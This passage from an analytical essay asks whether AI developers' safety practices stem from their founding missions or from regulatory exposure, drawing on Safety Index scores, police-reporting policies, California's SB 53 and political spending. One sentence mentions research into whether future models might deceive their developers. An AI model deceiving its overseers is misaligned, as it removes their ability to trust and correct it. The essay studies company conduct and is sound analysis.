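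Grouping the companies by founding mission fits the scores even better. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Separating those two from the other seven accounts for 64% of the variance, and adding DeepMind to the pair, whose founders also worried about dangerous AI, raises this to 85%. However, a grouping that fits well is easy to find after seeing the scores, and these three companies also have American owners and signed the whole EU Code of Practice.

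These percentages don't estimate how much a company's score would change if it moved to another country, because the American developers also tend to have more money and computing power and publish in the language most reviewers read. Part of the gap also comes from the Index itself, which includes an indicator for whether a company reported on its safety practices to the G7 group of rich democracies. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country.

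Whether a company is American accounts for 51% of the variance in Safety Index scores but just 2% in the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored only slightly higher than others in the Transparency Index. The nine American companies average 43 out of 100, and the other four average 35.5. The two indexes cover different companies and topics, but if being American made developers more open in general, the effect should appear in both.

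### Four comparisons

Four narrower comparisons can help to separate mission from exposure:

| Comparison | If exposure is the main cause | If mission is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under the same law | They behave alike | They behave differently |
| Measures no law or customer requires | Few companies adopt them | Companies with a safety mission adopt them |
| Conduct around a legal deadline | It changes sharply | It changes little |
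| One company in several markets | It follows local rules | It behaves the same everywhere |

Each can mislead on its own. For example, two companies under the same law may behave differently because one has more demanding customers.

### Companies under the same law

AI companies sometimes report private conversations to the police without a government request. American law permits this in emergencies but generally does not require it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of six American companies, using 27 public documents. Because the companies share this legal structure, the paper treats differences between their policies as the companies' own choices.

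In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026, a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic reported her, and she now faces a charge of making written threats.

The companies' stated policies vary considerably:

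| Company | When it may report a conversation | Says that people make the decision | Names police or government as recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, or crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | Yes |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and threats to property | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No | Yes |
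| Google | To protect rights, property or safety | No | No |
| xAI | To protect rights, property or personal safety | No | No |

OpenAI has the narrowest and most detailed policy, while Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" over what it reports. No company explains which facts would lead it to report someone or promises to tell the user afterwards.

A safety mission does not guarantee a precise policy. But OpenAI's lead depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice is narrow, while its privacy policy still allows it to share information to protect property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the notice. If the privacy policy takes priority instead, none of the six companies limits its reports to threats to life or physical safety.

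The companies may have chosen these differences themselves, but not necessarily because of their missions. OpenAI has far more consumer users than Anthropic, so it probably sees more threatening conversations. It also had good reason to explain how it handles them. It described its limits on police referrals in August 2025, the month the Raine family sued, and published a fuller notice two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

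The study also can't show which company is safest. A narrow policy protects people who are only venting or writing fiction, but it could miss a real attack. Anthropic might keep broad discretion because it is concerned about safety, or merely because its lawyers want flexibility.

The Index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, although all three are subject to the same American rules. Law alone cannot explain that spread, but differences in customers and publicity might.

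### Measures no law requires

A company that does more than the law requires must have another reason, which could be its mission. The Index covers several such measures:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed public description of how its models should behave | Yes | Yes | No | Promised | No |
| Safety report to the G7 process | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
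| Public whistleblower policy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reply to the 2026 Index survey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm | No | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI do best on the five measures, as one would expect if founding mission matters, and xAI has none of them. Most of the measures are cheap, but one is expensive: a controlled trial comparing how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model. No company ran such a trial for its flagship model in the Index.

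Z.ai is another exception. Its chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Signing takes little effort, but this statement called for a ban on something many leading companies are trying to build.

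### Does Anthropic do it for its customers?

Some measures that no law requires are still good for business. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

Anthropic depends heavily on those businesses. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Claude is much less popular with consumers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* includes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

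Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's business customers can leave at any time, while the company has promised to spend billions on cloud computing. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a scandal drove customers away, Anthropic would still face enormous bills, so it would want to look trustworthy even if it cared only about profit.

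Business demand is a good explanation for Anthropic's security certificates and its work on making agents follow instructions. It is a weaker explanation for research on whether future models might deceive their developers, because few customers ask for it. That research may still help Anthropic sell more reliable agents.

The dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is better evidence that Anthropic's mission influenced its practice, because this customer wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic lost the contract and increased its legal exposure by refusing. Some employees and civilian buyers may have approved, but a company concerned only with exposure would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

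Anthropic refused those two uses but accepted other military work. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, it had dropped an earlier ban on military work, and one of the Index's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". xAI, by contrast, has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints".

Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 is another measure that no law required. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The delay went a little further than his reading suggested, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the long pause Anthropic once implied it might make.

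### What changes at a deadline

Anthropic wrote its first safety framework too early for SB 53 to have prompted it, but on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, the company explained how it would comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so.

The law's influence on Meta is easier to see. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same words. Meta has also committed to giving authorities summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, much as SB 53 requires.

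Copying a statute's wording strongly suggests that lawyers wrote the policy to comply with the statute. The policy may still give Meta employees a reporting channel they would not otherwise have, but the company's non-disparagement agreement could discourage them from speaking out.

xAI seems to have changed its documents more than its organisation. It had finished its framework by the time SB 53 took effect, but in June 2026 the Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

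Deadlines are an imperfect test because companies prepare for them months or years ahead, which spreads the law's effect over a long period. Developers also release models so often that some safety document is likely to change near any date. A better comparison would follow companies just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers, but the Index covers too few companies for that.

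### One company in several markets

When a company behaves differently in two countries, local rules are a likely reason. Meta withheld some open models from European companies, and X blocked certain AI-generated images only where they were illegal. In both cases, regulatory exposure probably explains the difference better than founding mission does.

A company that behaves the same everywhere is harder to interpret. Cheon and colleagues found no document from Anthropic, Meta or xAI that sets different rules for reporting conversations in different jurisdictions. This could reflect principles that each company holds across its markets, but one policy is also easier to write and apply than twenty. Internal practice may also differ from the published text.

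Pressure in one country can also affect what a company tells people in others. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and could now report someone who had not stated a target, method or time. It added the change to a public notice in April 2026. A comparison between Canada and the United States would show the same rule in both countries and might not reveal the Canadian influence.

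Companies' attitudes to regulation are consistent across markets. Anthropic signed the whole EU Code and endorsed bills in California and Illinois. Meta refused to sign the Code, lobbied to limit the EU's AI Act, opposed California's SB 1047, and belonged to trade groups that opposed the New York and Illinois bills. This suggests that each company has a general view of regulation and does not simply adapt to local politics. That view could come from its mission or from how much regulation would cost it.

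### When exposure is a choice

So far, these comparisons have treated exposure as something that happens to a company. But a company can also choose its exposure by supporting a law, selling to cautious customers or inviting outside evaluators in. If its mission led it to make those choices, some of the effect of exposure is really an effect of mission:

**Total effect of mission = direct effect + (mission's effect on exposure × exposure's effect on practice)**

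Suppose a safety mission directly raises a company's Index score by 0.6 points and also leads the company to accept one extra unit of exposure, which raises the score by another 0.4. The mission's total effect is 1.0 point, but a researcher who compared only companies with equal exposure would find an effect of 0.6.

The companies' positions on SB 53 show how this can happen. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists Anthropic as the only frontier developer among its registered supporters. Chamber of Progress and other industry groups opposed the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

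| Company | California's SB 53, 2025 | Illinois's SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Sources conflict | Endorsed |
| Google | Trade group opposed it unless amended | Trade group opposed it |
| Meta | Sources conflict | Trade group opposed it |
| xAI | No public stance | No public stance |

The Future of Life Institute records no public stance on SB 53 from OpenAI or Meta, while Government Technology calls them two of the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Both accounts could be partly right if the companies lobbied against the bill without formally opposing it. Wolffe reports in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money* that Meta also launched a political fund to fight what it considered excessive state regulation of AI.

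In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If Anthropic believed this, it was accepting legal exposure partly to protect its own future safety practices from competition. A researcher who held exposure constant would remove the effect of that decision on those practices.

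However, Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill. The endorsement came three days after the latest amendments, and legislators had already narrowed the bill by dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. KQED reported the signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

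Anthropic could also gain commercially, since the law would cost it little and less prepared competitors would have to catch up. A company with no safety mission would support such a law in the same position. But Anthropic was in that position only because it had adopted the measures early, plausibly because of its mission.

Political spending is somewhat better evidence than an endorsement. In 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is 20 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped found, has raised more than $125 million and opposes measures such as mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups.

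Support for a law can still be a poor guide to a company's own practice. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024, although it was much stricter than SB 53. Two years later, xAI had the lowest score of any American company in the Index.

A safety mission can also create regulatory exposure that discourages safety measures. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. If that is right, Anthropic is keeping a position that increases its legal risk, the opposite of what exposure alone would predict.

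A fairer comparison would control only for regulatory exposure that a company did not choose, such as a new law in its home state that it neither sought nor shaped. Exposure it took on because of its mission should count as part of the mission's effect. Most real cases fall in between. Anthropic did not write SB 53, for example, but it supported the bill, and its earlier framework helped show legislators what they could require.
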